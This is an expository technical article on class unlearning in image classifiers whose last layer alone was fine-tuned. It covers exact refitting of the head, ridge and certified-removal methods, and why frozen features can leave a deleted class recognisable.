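# Forgetting classes in models whose last layer alone was fine-tuned, and what earlier layers still hold

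## Last-layer transfer learning and two meanings of forgetting a class

Transfer learning reuses a neural network trained on one task to solve another. The form that takes the least computation freezes every layer of the pretrained network except the last, and trains a new last layer on the new task. Machine unlearning tries to remove training data, or what a model learned from that data, from a trained model. Class unlearning does this for whole classes, such as every photograph of one person or every image of one kind of object.

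In last-layer transfer learning, only the last layer learns from the new task's examples, so changing that layer may be enough to make the model forget a class. Whether it is enough depends on what "forgetting" means and on which images the frozen earlier layers learned from before the transfer.

### The feature extractor and the head

An image classifier is a stack of layers. All the layers before the last make up the feature extractor, written $\phi$, which turns an input $x$ (the pixels of a photograph, say) into a vector of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. The last layer is the head. It consists of a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class and a vector $b$ with one constant per class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole classifier as

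$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b.$$

To score each class, the classifier multiplies the class's row of weights by the features, entry by entry, sums the products, and adds the class's constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. To get probabilities, it applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

The head therefore does very little. Each row of $W$ is a direction in feature space, and a class scores higher the further an input's features lie in that direction. Fitting a row that picks out a class is easy if the extractor puts that class well away from the others, but no head can tell two classes apart if the extractor puts them in the same place.

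### Training only the last layer

*Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), the official tutorial for the deep-learning library PyTorch, shows the procedure. It starts from ResNet-18, a network pretrained on ImageNet, which holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The new task is to tell ants from bees, with about 120 training images of each. The code replaces the old 1,000-row head with a two-row head that has random weights, and trains only the new head. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so the new head has 1,026 parameters, compared with roughly eleven million in the frozen layers.

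This run took 28 seconds and reached 94.8% accuracy on the validation images. Training all the layers took 37 seconds and reached 92.8%. Freezing did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, but the gap is only three photographs out of about 150, too few to show that freezing gives a better classifier.

Training only the last layer can give worse results than training all layers. In a small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), with 30 images for the new task and results averaged over eight runs, a network trained from scratch reached 63.6%, a new head on a frozen extractor 69.5%, and careful training of all layers 76.7%. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) explains that a frozen extractor's features cannot adapt to images unlike those used in pretraining, which is often a serious handicap for work such as outlining tumours. The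 usual rule, as stated by Ye, Zhu and colleagues in *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022), is to train only the last layer when the new task closely resembles the old one.

Another reason to freeze today's large extractors is that many different heads can use the features from one pass of an image, which saves a great deal of computation. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) designed DINOv3, a vision model from Meta with seven billion parameters, to stay frozen. Sharing an extractor also makes forgetting harder, since changing the extractor for one head changes the input to every other head.

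In what follows, a "frozen" extractor is one whose weights and normalisation averages both stay fixed. Chilamkurthy's code leaves the extractor's weights unchanged but still runs the network in training mode, so ResNet's normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages, keep updating those averages from the ant and bee images. A trace of the new data therefore enters the extractor.

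### Class unlearning and the retrained reference

Class unlearning divides a model's classes into forget classes, which the model should lose, and retain classes, which it should keep. The forget data are the training examples of the forget classes. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for retain-class inputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) measures forget accuracy on both the training images of the class and new test images, because accuracy might fall on one set but not the other.

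These numbers need something to stand against. The usual standard is the retrained reference: a model trained by the same procedure on the same data, minus the forget data. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so the reference is really a spread of possible models. Sepahvand, Dumoulin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning*, state the comparison precisely. Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that a training procedure produces from data $S$, let $S'$ be the forget data, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the unlearning procedure. Then for every set $B$ of possible models,

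$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S),S')\in B] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S\setminus S')\in B]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearned model and the retrained one follow the same distribution, and the unlearning is exact.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, approximate this spread by training ten reference models from different random seeds. They also prove that a model's features can differ from a retrained model's even when the two models' outputs match on every input in a dataset, because the head can compensate for the difference.

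For transfer learning, Sepahvand and colleagues define the reference as a rerun of the transfer, from the same pretrained network, without the forget data. When only the last layer is fine-tuned, the rerun leaves the extractor $\phi$ unchanged, so the original model and the retrained reference give every image the same features and differ only in the head. Deleting data exactly then requires changing only the head, which *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) does with a formula instead of retraining.

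Sepahvand and colleagues point out that the reference can still reflect the forget data. If that data helped someone choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training, a rerun with the same settings preserves that choice. In 2024, Dziugaite and colleagues proposed a relaxed definition that accepts such traces, and Sepahvand and colleagues adapt it to transfer learning.

The reference's forget accuracy is zero almost by construction. Nothing in training leads a head to predict a label that none of its examples carry, whatever the features look like. Gao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Accuracy on the class chosen for forgetting was about 94% in the original networks and 0% in networks retrained without it.

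### A worked example with three classes

Suppose an extractor produces two features, and the images of three classes land near three points: A near (1, 0), B near (0, 1) and C near (−1, −1). Each class's row in the head equals its point, and the constants are zero. A new image has features (−0.9, −1.1). Its score for C is (−1)(−0.9) + (−1)(−1.1) = 2.0, and the softmax gives C a probability of about 0.91. Row C is then deleted, and the softmax is applied to the two remaining scores.

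| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| Probability with the full head | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Probability with row C deleted | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

The classifier now labels the new image A, with little confidence. It never outputs C, so forget accuracy is zero. But the image's features are still (−0.9, −1.1), far from those of any A or B image. Suppose someone has three labelled images of C, with features (−0.8, −1.0), (−1.1, −1.1) and (−1.1, −0.9). Their average is (−1, −1). Adding this average as a new row restores the old head without any training, and the classifier again labels the new image C, with probability 0.91.

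The retrained reference requires fitting a fresh head to A and B alone. The images of C have no influence on this head, but the same three labelled images would still restore the class.

### Removing influence and making a class unrecognisable

Forgetting a class can mean removing the influence of the deleted examples, so that the model is as it would have been without them. It can also mean making the class unrecognisable, so that nobody can identify it from anything the model computes.

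Research on unlearning first focused on removing the influence of training data, largely because of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take the article to cover trained models too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still in dispute. They write mainly about generative AI, and call removing training data and suppressing unwanted outputs "fundamentally different goals". In their example, a model might still draw something that resembles Spiderman even if every picture of him were taken out of the training set. In the three-class example, deleting row C is suppression in this sense. Making the class unrecognisable requires more, because the class must be undetectable in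 the model's features as well as absent from its answers.

A company might sort photographs by who is in them, using a face extractor trained on strangers and a head trained on its own customers. When one customer asks it to delete her pictures, it deletes them and retrains the head on everyone else. Nothing in the model now depends on her pictures. Yet anyone with access to the features and a few photographs of her from elsewhere can fit a new row of the head that recognises her. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) describes a face service in this position, which honours a deletion request but goes on releasing features that identify the person.

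The opposite failure can also happen. Suppose a service's policy forbids it to identify some category of object, whichever pictures it learned the category from. One remedy in the same work leaves the network unchanged and alters the features before release, so that features of the forbidden category look like those of permitted ones. New classifiers trained on the altered features rarely recognise the category. But the old pictures still influence the system, because the weights that learned from them stay in use and the operator works out the alteration from the same pictures. The remedy suits the policy, which concerns what outsiders can identify, but it would not suit a person who wanted her pictures to have no further effect on the model.

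Some people care only about removing their data's influence on the model. Sepahvand and colleagues consider a data owner who withdraws permission to train on their data but may still want the finished system to work well for people like them. A model that could no longer recognise that owner's class would serve them badly.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, argue for the stricter aim, which they call "knowledge deletion". They reason that users judge a deployed model by what it does, and won't believe it has forgotten a class that it still recognises through what it learned from other data. They test the features because editing the final layer could be enough to meet an aim stated only in terms of outputs. Cai and colleagues make this aim measurable. Their test trains a new classifier on the released features with correct labels, then counts how many fresh forget-class inputs it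 gets right. The class is unrecognisable to a family of classifiers if none of them exceeds a chosen tolerance on this count.

Whether the condition holds depends on the type of classifier used and on which features outsiders receive. A more flexible classifier may detect a class that linear classifiers cannot. If the operator publishes the weights, the condition also applies to the outputs of every intermediate layer.

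A serious objection to the stricter aim is that it works against the purpose of transfer learning. People reuse an extractor because its features separate classes it never trained on. Cai and colleagues find that even networks retrained without a class usually leave it recognisable, and that it is more recognisable in more accurate networks. Making one particular class unreadable would require an exception to that general ability, and retraining does not provide one.

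Published definitions sometimes conflate the two aims. In *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) study models that inherit weights from other models, including through transfer learning. They define unlearning as removing the influence of data, then restate it as removing the effect of certain labels on the model's predictions. Their main evidence that a single class has been completely unlearned is 0% accuracy on its label. In the three-class example, deleting C's row also reduces accuracy on C to 0%, but it does not make C unrecognisable. If the rows for A and B were trained alongside C, the deletion does not remove C's influence on them either.

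### What the extractor learned from

The worked example did not specify how the extractor learned to place C at (−1, −1). It may have learned this from the images that somebody now wants to delete, from other images of the same class, or without any images of that class. The features could be identical in all three cases, but the fact that the class is still recognisable means something different in each.

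| Situation | What the extractor's training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen class | No images of the class | Chest X-rays, with an extractor trained on ImageNet |
| Class seen elsewhere | Other images of the class | Aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with an extractor trained on ImageNet, which has its own aeroplanes |
| Deleted examples seen | The very images now up for deletion | A network trained from the start on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which must then forget aeroplanes |

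In last-layer transfer, the extractor has normally either never seen the class or seen it only in other data, because its training ended before the new task's data was used. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) gives a typical example. It fits small heads for CIFAR-10 and other image datasets on frozen extractors pretrained on ImageNet. Deleting the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from such a model doesn't change the extractor, which never trained on them but still learned about aeroplanes from ImageNet.

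These cases are harder to separate in practice. Chilamkurthy describes the ants and bees as a very small subset of ImageNet, which was also used to train the extractor. If the same photographs were in the pretraining set, the extractor was trained on the deleted examples, even though the model looks like an ordinary case of transfer. With the largest extractors, it can be hard to tell whether pretraining included a class. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 on a huge collection of unlabelled images with ImageNet mixed in, so someone who fits a head to it can seldom show that an everyday class was absent. Unlabelled images still count as exposure to a class, since an extractor can learn to group images of aeroplanes without ever receiving the word.

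If the deleted examples were used in pretraining, changing the head cannot remove their influence. *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks* (2024) studies this case for a simple family of text models. An operator who releases both the extractor and the head has to unlearn the examples from the extractor itself, which is exactly as hard as unlearning them from the original pretrained model.

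Most published experiments on class unlearning are of this last kind. Kim and colleagues tabulate eight earlier studies, which used small image collections such as CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and house numbers; six of them removed a single class. In the standard design, which Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues also use, the whole network trains on every class and the unlearning method then has to remove one. When a forget class stays recognisable in such a network, the reason may be partly a trace of the deleted images and partly the general ability of good features to separate classes. In a last-layer model whose extractor never saw the deleted images, only this general ability can be the reason.

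## When changing the last layer is exact unlearning

An operator who trained only the last layer of a model can delete a class exactly by fitting a new last layer without that class, provided the earlier layers never learned from the deleted images.

1. Pretraining produced the extractor $\phi$ without the forget data, and nothing has changed $\phi$ since. It would be the same extractor if the forget data had never existed.
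2. The finished model is $\phi$ plus a head, so the forget data can have affected it only through the head.
3. The procedure that fits the head receives a list of feature vectors and their labels. Striking the forget data off this list leaves the other entries unchanged, because $\phi$ computes each image's features without reference to any other image.
4. Fitting a fresh head to the shortened list is how one makes the retrained reference in the first place.

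If the fitting involves randomness, the new head and the reference head follow the same distribution, but their weights may differ. Least squares and logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, each have a single best solution. If training runs until it reaches that solution, the two heads have identical weights, wherever training started. If training stops early, a head that started from the old weights still depends on them, so the operator should start from fresh ones.

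Refitting a head is fast. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, deleted 50 random training images from STL10, a ten-class image collection, and retrained. Refitting only the head on CLIP, OpenAI's public image extractor, took 59 seconds and gave 98.4% accuracy. Resetting and retraining the extractor as well took 9,380 seconds. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch took 1,210 seconds and gave 75.4% accuracy.

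The match with the reference also survives later training of the head. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, take two models that give the same outputs on a set of images but may compute different features. They update each head by one training step on one image, measure how far the outputs have drifted apart, and repeat this for every image. After scaling for the size of each step, they prove that the squared disagreements add up to

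$$\left\|\Phi_1\Phi_1^\top-\Phi_2\Phi_2^\top\right\|_F^2 .$$

Each row of $\Phi_1$ holds the first model's features for one image, and $\Phi_2$ holds the second model's. The formula sums the squared entries of $\Phi_1 - \Phi_2$. This sum is zero for a refitted last-layer model and its reference because they share an extractor. Two models with different extractors can match on every output and still produce different outputs after one more training step.

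### How the conditions fail

Normalisation layers can break the first step unnoticed, because in training mode they keep updating their running averages, as in Chilamkurthy's code. By default, PyTorch replaces a tenth of each average at every batch. After 60 batches, less than 0.2% of the original averages is left, and the features depend on images that someone may want deleted. Refitting the head on the altered extractor does not remove this dependence. The operator has to reload the original averages, recompute all the features and then refit the head.

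Training mode also breaks the third step, because it makes one image's features depend on the other images in its batch. Quan, Wu and Montana's *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* therefore requires identical preprocessing everywhere and evaluation mode, which switches off such effects. If some randomness is unavoidable, the operator can store each image's features when it arrives and use the stored copy to delete the image later.

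Many systems have another step between the extractor and the head, such as rescaling each feature by its average and spread in the training set, or keeping only the most useful features. If the forget data was used to fit this step, refitting the head alone doesn't remove all of that data's influence. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*. It sorts feature vectors into cells around a set of centres and stores a few sums for each cell, so deleting an example means subtracting its share. If all the inputs were used to place the centres, subtraction removes everything the model learned from the example's label, but the input still affects where the centres lie. To remove the input's influence too, they place the centres using a small random sample, typically at most 1% of the data, and rebuild the system whenever a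 deleted example is in that sample.

That arrangement suits scattered deletion requests better than deleting a whole class. A 0.5% sample would include about 25 images from a class of 5,000, so deleting the class would almost certainly require a rebuild.

Sepahvand and colleagues point out that settings chosen using the forget data also carry traces of it. After each deletion, Liu, Qu and colleagues repeat their search for the learning rate and length of training. To forget a whole class, the operator would also have to remove its images from the validation set used to choose these settings.

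If the extractor trained on the forget data, the first step of the argument is false. The extractor may even lack features that retraining without that data would have produced, as Dolgova and colleagues show with a small constructed example. Their inputs contain a shortcut that predicts the label for every example, and a subtler pattern that predicts it for most examples but points the wrong way in a small group. The sizes are set so that the pattern's two effects cancel, so a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A model trained without the small group learns the pattern, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This holds however small a fraction of the data the group is. No new head could turn the first model into the second, because the first extractor never computed the feature that the second relies on.

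Researchers usually assume that an extractor is clean rather than checking. Liu, Qu and colleagues, for example, assume that CLIP's pretraining data raise no privacy concerns because the 400 million captioned images came from the public internet. But people who appear in public photographs may later want them deleted.

### Ridge regression, where the answer is a formula

Ridge regression fits the head by least squares with a penalty on large weights. It has an exact solution that one can write down, which makes it the clearest case for seeing what deleting a class does to a head. Write $f_i=\phi(x_i)$ for the features of image $i$, and let $y_{ic}$ be 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 if it does not. The row of weights $w_c$ minimises

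$$\sum_i \left(y_{ic}-w_c\cdot f_i\right)^2+\lambda\|w_c\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(G+\lambda I)\,w_c=m_c$, and so

$$w_c=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}m_c,\qquad G=\sum_i f_i f_i^\top,\qquad m_c=\sum_{i\in c} f_i .$$

The matrix $G$ adds up the outer product of every image's features with themselves, whatever the image's class. The vector $m_c$ adds up the features of class $c$ only. Deleting class $c$ therefore does two things. It removes $m_c$, and with it the row $w_c$. It also subtracts the class's part of $G$, which we can write $G_c$, and this changes the row of every class $k$ that stays:

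$$w_k^{\text{new}}=(G-G_c+\lambda I)^{-1}m_k .$$

Take one image at each of the three points from the earlier example, A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, −1), with $\lambda=1$ and no constants. In that example each row of the head simply equalled its class's point. Here ridge regression fits the rows together. With all three images,

$$G+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad (G+I)^{-1}=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

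Without C, $G$ is the identity matrix, $G+I$ is twice that, and its inverse halves whatever it multiplies.

| | Fitted to A, B and C | Refitted without C |
|---|---|---|
| Row for A | (0.375, −0.125) | (0.5, 0) |
| Row for B | (−0.125, 0.375) | (0, 0.5) |
| Row for C | (−0.25, −0.25) | none |

Deleting row C and leaving the other two alone is not exact unlearning, because someone who has the old rows for A and B, and knows images A and B and the value of $\lambda$, can recover the deleted image's features, apart from their sign. They can put the two rows side by side as a matrix and invert it to get $G+I$. Subtracting the identity and the parts due to A and B leaves a matrix with 1 in every position, which is the outer product of the deleted image's features, (−1, −1), with themselves.

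You could not detect any of this from the outputs. For an image with features $(a,b)$, the score for A exceeds the score for B by $0.5a-0.5b$ under both the old rows and the refitted ones, so both give every possible image the same label and the same softmax probabilities. They agree because the example is symmetric. If C had been at (−1, −2), the old rows would label an image at (1, 1.2) as A, but the refitted head would label it B.

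Deleting the row is enough when each remaining class's old row $w_k$ still solves the new equation. Substituting $w_k$ leaves an error of $G_c w_k$, which is zero only if every deleted image scores exactly zero for class $k$. Real features will hardly ever meet this condition for every remaining class. In the example, C's score for A is −0.25.

A head that uses each class's average features as its row is different because its rows don't depend on one another, so deleting one is exact unlearning. But averages alone are not enough for ridge regression. Quan, Wu and Montana show this with two pairs of images, one with features at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the other at (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both pairs have the same sum, but they contribute different matrices to $G$.

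### Certified removal for logistic heads

Most heads minimise a logistic or softmax loss, which has no closed-form solution. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for deleting examples from a logistic head with a guarantee and without refitting it. Much of the later work builds on this method.

It begins with a Newton step. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights. They sit at the bottom of the loss on all the data, where the slope is zero. Once some examples go, the loss on the rest has a slope at $w^*$, equal and opposite to what the deleted examples contributed. Newton's method replaces this loss with a quadratic bowl that has the same slope and curvature at $w^*$, and jumps to the bottom of the bowl:

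$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the deleted examples' contribution to the gradient, including their share of the penalty, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data.

The least-squares loss is quadratic, so one step gives exactly the retrained solution. In the ridge example, image C contributes a slope of (0.25, 0.25) to row A, leaving out a factor of two that cancels. The retained curvature is 2 in each direction. Dividing the slope by this curvature gives a step of (0.125, 0.125), which takes row A from (0.375, −0.125) to (0.5, 0).

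The curvature of a logistic loss changes as the weights move, so the step stops a little short. Guo and colleagues measure the shortfall by the gradient residual, which is the slope that remains at $w^-$, and bound its size. They then explain why a small residual is not enough. Suppose each training image has a feature unique to it. Training with a penalty gives that feature's weight a non-zero value if the image is in the data and exactly zero if it isn't. If a deletion method leaves the weight tiny but not zero, someone who inspects the weight can still tell that the image was there.

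They hide the residual with noise, which they add during the original training and not at deletion. The training loss gets an extra term $b\cdot w$, where $b$ is a random vector that the operator keeps secret. If a deletion leaves a residual $u$, the resulting weights are exactly what retraining would have given had the random vector been $b-u$. When $u$ is small compared with the spread of $b$, the vectors $b$ and $b-u$ are almost equally likely, and nobody can tell from the weights which of the two histories occurred. If the residual is at most $\epsilon'$ and each entry of $b$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $c\epsilon'/\epsilon$, the method satisfies the $(\epsilon,\delta)$ inequality given earlier for unlearning, with

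$$\delta=1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

For $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the noise has to be about 4.4 times the bound on the residual. Any given outcome is then at most about 2.7 times more or less likely after deletion than after retraining with noise, apart from a slack of one in ten thousand. Each deletion uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when it runs out, the operator refits the head from scratch with fresh noise.

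Two of the experiments use frozen public extractors, so only the linear model has to be changed to remove data, as Guo and colleagues remark. Both experiments use $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$.

| | LSUN (photographs of scenes) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor | ResNeXt-101, from a billion Instagram images and ImageNet | RoBERTa, a language model |
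| Classes | 10 | 2 |
| Time for one deletion | 0.48 s | 0.07 s |
| Time to retrain the head | 124 s | 61.5 s |

Preparing a model for deletions lowers its accuracy even before anyone requests one, because the operator has to train with noise and a stronger penalty. On LSUN, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in a head that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before refitting.

They also offer a partial remedy for an extractor that did train on private data. If its training was differentially private, meaning it added enough noise that no single example could change the result much, the guarantees for the extractor and the head can be added together. On images of house numbers, with $\epsilon$ near 0.1, a private extractor with a removable head reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network with private training throughout reached 22.7%. These models supported ten deletions. Covering a class with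 thousands of images would require far more noise.

### Why a whole class is harder to certify

Guo and colleagues had single examples and small batches in mind. For logistic regression with features of length at most 1, their worst-case bound on the residual after deleting $m$ of $n$ examples in one step is

$$\frac{m^2}{\lambda^2(n-m)} .$$

The bound for deleting one image shrinks as the dataset grows, but for deleting one of ten equal classes, so that $m=n/10$, it becomes $n/(90\lambda^2)$, which grows with the dataset. The paper also gives a sharper bound, computed from the actual data, that was several orders of magnitude smaller on handwritten digits. But each class in the LSUN experiment has 100,000 images, about ten times the number of deletions reported there.

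Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, study deletions that are not a random sample of the data, such as the deletion of particular classes. In these cases the Newton step approximates the retrained model poorly, so the bound loosens and the operator has to add more noise. On CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network rather than a frozen extractor, they found that accuracy fell further behind retraining as the deletions became more lopsided. To reduce the problem, they take several shorter Newton steps and recompute the curvature each time.

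*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a certified method that works however far apart the old and retrained weights are, using regularised logistic regression as the working example. It also proves that the two sets of weights are close if the unlearned model still predicts the removed data well. Class deletion doesn't meet that condition, because a head with no row for the deleted class misclassifies every image of that class.

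Other recent work reduces the noise or tracks it over many deletions. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) gets the same guarantee with less noise by fitting the amount of noise to the retained data. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes systems that may keep an unpublished copy of the model between deletions from stricter systems that must start each deletion from the last published version.

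Certified removal is often unnecessary for deleting a class from a last-layer model. If the operator still has the retained images or their features, refitting the last layer is exact and needs no noise. Retraining the LSUN head on a million images took 124 seconds. Certified removal is useful when deletion requests arrive often and one at a time, or when the retained data are no longer available.

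### Recent methods for heads on frozen extractors

Quan, Wu and Montana apply the ridge formula to data spread over many owners, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. Each owner computes features locally and sends the server only its contribution to $G$ and to the class sums. To delete data, the owner sends that data's contribution for the server to subtract. The server then solves for the head, and the result does not depend on the order of the requests. With 768 features, $G$ has about 590,000 entries, however many images it summarises. *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning* (2025) had already used closed-form heads for exact deletion where one party holds all the data.

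They tested the method with 100 simulated owners on three image collections and one collection of tweets. On CIFAR-10, with features from DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, the head reached 98.0% accuracy, the same as ridge regression on the pooled data. On handwritten characters, the weights differed from those of the pooled solution by about one part in a billion when the server used double precision. In single precision, the difference reached half a percent for one version of the method. "Exact" here therefore means apart from rounding errors, and the warning about tiny leftover weights applies in principle to those errors too.

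They also give a shortcut that updates the inverse of $G+\lambda I$ and saves work when a request covers few images. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, many more than the 768 features, so for a whole class it is simpler to subtract and solve again. In their experiments they delete random fifths of the data or single images, never a whole class, but the theorem covers any subset.

A head with several layers has no formula for its trained weights and may have many good solutions. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) certifies deletion for such heads by adding noise during training. The method first shrinks the old weights to a fixed maximum length. It then trains on the retained data, limiting the size of every update and adding Gaussian noise to it. The forget data can affect the result only through the starting weights, and each noisy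 step makes that influence harder to detect. After enough noisy steps, ordinary training on the retained data restores accuracy. The guarantee compares the result with what the same noisy procedure would produce from a model that never used the forget data.

One experiment used a three-layer head on a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The certificate covered the whole model because the extractor was public and unchanged. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the head reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes through the data, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. These savings are small, and the guarantee is weaker than the one retraining the head from scratch would give.

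In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) carry out the Newton step using only the trained head and the forget data, for cases where the retained data no longer exist. They therefore have to estimate $H$, the curvature of the loss on the retained data. They make small changes to the weights in many random directions, record how the loss on the forget data changes, and find the curvature that best fits those changes, assuming that the retained loss would have changed by about the same amount. On CIFAR-10 with a linear head on a frozen ResNet-18, deleting a random 5% of the data this way matched retraining. At 10%, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than after retraining, and at 15% it was 14 to 15 points lower.

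The assumption is reasonable for a random sample, which resembles the data it came from, but doubtful for a class. In the three-point example, the matrix for the deleted image has 1 in every position and the matrix for the retained images is the identity, so neither can be used to estimate the other. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the retained dataset with a substitute and adds more noise the less the two resemble each other. With a ridge head, an operator can avoid the problem by keeping $G$ and the class sums from the start, because exact deletion then requires only the forget data.

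### The guarantee and recognition

Every guarantee in this section compares an unlearned model with one that never used the forget data, but none limits how well either model can recognise anything. As a reference, Ahmed and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and retrained the head on the rest. The retrained head labelled 72% of the deleted images correctly, the same as its accuracy on test images. The deleted images no longer had any influence, and the head recognised them because it had learned from similar images.

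After a whole class is deleted, a new classifier fitted to other pictures of it can still recognise it, like the customer's face in the earlier example. How well it does so depends only on those pictures and on $\phi$, which is the same in the unlearned model and the retrained reference. Exact unlearning therefore leaves the class as recognisable as it is in the reference, which for a last-layer model means as recognisable as before the deletion.

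With a ridge head, the same arithmetic can add images as well as delete them. Quan, Wu and Montana added back the images they had deleted and recovered the original head, apart from rounding. The added image doesn't have to be the deleted one. In the three-point example, adding any new image of C with features (−1, −1) to $G$ and to an empty $m_C$ restores all three original rows.

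## Head-only unlearning judged by the model's outputs

Many published unlearning methods alter the old head's weights instead of refitting them. They do this until the model stops predicting the forget class, and then measure accuracy. Forget accuracy falls to zero this way, often within seconds, whether or not the extractor learned from the forget class.

### Removing a class from a family of transferred models

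One experiment in *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later version of *Fishers Harvest*, uses last-layer transfer. A base network trains on labels 0 to 90 of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Two models inherit from it and fine-tune the last layer, one on labels 0 to 92 and the other on 0 to 98. A request to remove a class then affects all three models. Retraining has to follow the order of inheritance, starting with the base, but the paper's method, Fisher Inheritance Unlearning (FIUn), changes each model's head separately, so it can work on all three at once.

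FIUn first estimates how much each weight in the head matters to a set of images. Its measure is the Fisher information, here the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct label as that weight changes. Let $F_l$ be the value for weight $l$ on all the training data and $\hat F_l$ the value on the forget data. The new weight is

$$\hat w_l=\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\tau F_l/\hat F_l,\;\eta\right)w_l & \text{if } \hat F_l/F_l>\gamma,\\[2pt] w_l & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

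The experiments set $\tau$ and $\gamma$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 0.1. A weight that matters more to the forget data than to the training data as a whole therefore shrinks to a tenth of its size or less, and every other weight stays the same.

For a softmax head, the loss gradient for the weight linking feature $j$ to class $c$ is the feature's value times the error in the probability of $c$. Most of the large errors in the forget class's row come from the forget images, so FIUn shrinks that row heavily. But a forget image that looks a little like a retain class also produces an error in that class's row, so FIUn can shrink retain rows too. This is probably why it lowers accuracy on the retain classes.

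Forget accuracy fell to 0% in all three models for both networks below. The retain accuracies are listed for the base model, the model with labels 0 to 92 and the model with labels 0 to 98, in that order.

| Network | Classes removed | Retain accuracy after retraining (%) | Retain accuracy after FIUn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 98.2, 96.0, 91.3 | 91.4, 86.2, 84.0 |
| AlexNet | 4 | 94.7, 96.5, 93.5 | 71.6, 71.4, 76.1 |
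| ResNet-18 | 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 89.1, 93.5, 95.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 80.2, 94.8, 97.0 |

FIUn took at most 0.26 seconds, compared with 20 to 43 seconds for retraining. The accuracy loss was much larger for DenseNet-161, a larger network, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Removing ten of those classes cut accuracy on the retained classes from 89.3% to 36.9% in the model with the most labels. All these accuracies are for training images, so they don't show how well the models classify new ones.

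The paper gives the number of labels removed in the transfer experiment but does not list them. Before unlearning, the base network correctly classified about 97% to 100% of the images with those labels, which it could have done only for classes it had trained on. The removed labels were therefore among labels 0 to 90, and the extractor had been trained on the images to be deleted.

Labels 91 to 98 (trout, tulip, turtle, wardrobe, whale, willow tree, wolf and woman in CIFAR-100's standard numbering) would be the pure last-layer case, because the base network never trained on them. It did train on related classes such as shark, rose and oak tree. An operator could remove any of the eight labels exactly by refitting the head. Exact removal of any label between 0 and 90 requires a new base network, which the retrained reference in this experiment has.

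Liu and colleagues measure forget accuracy, retain accuracy, the difference between the two, and time, but they don't test the features. FIUn freezes every layer before the last, so each image's features stay exactly the same.

They also compare changing only the last layer with changing the last seven layers or all of them, and find that changing only the last layer gives the best and steadiest results. But they judge the results by the gap between retain and forget accuracy, which a change to the last layer affects directly. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the class remains in the earlier layers.

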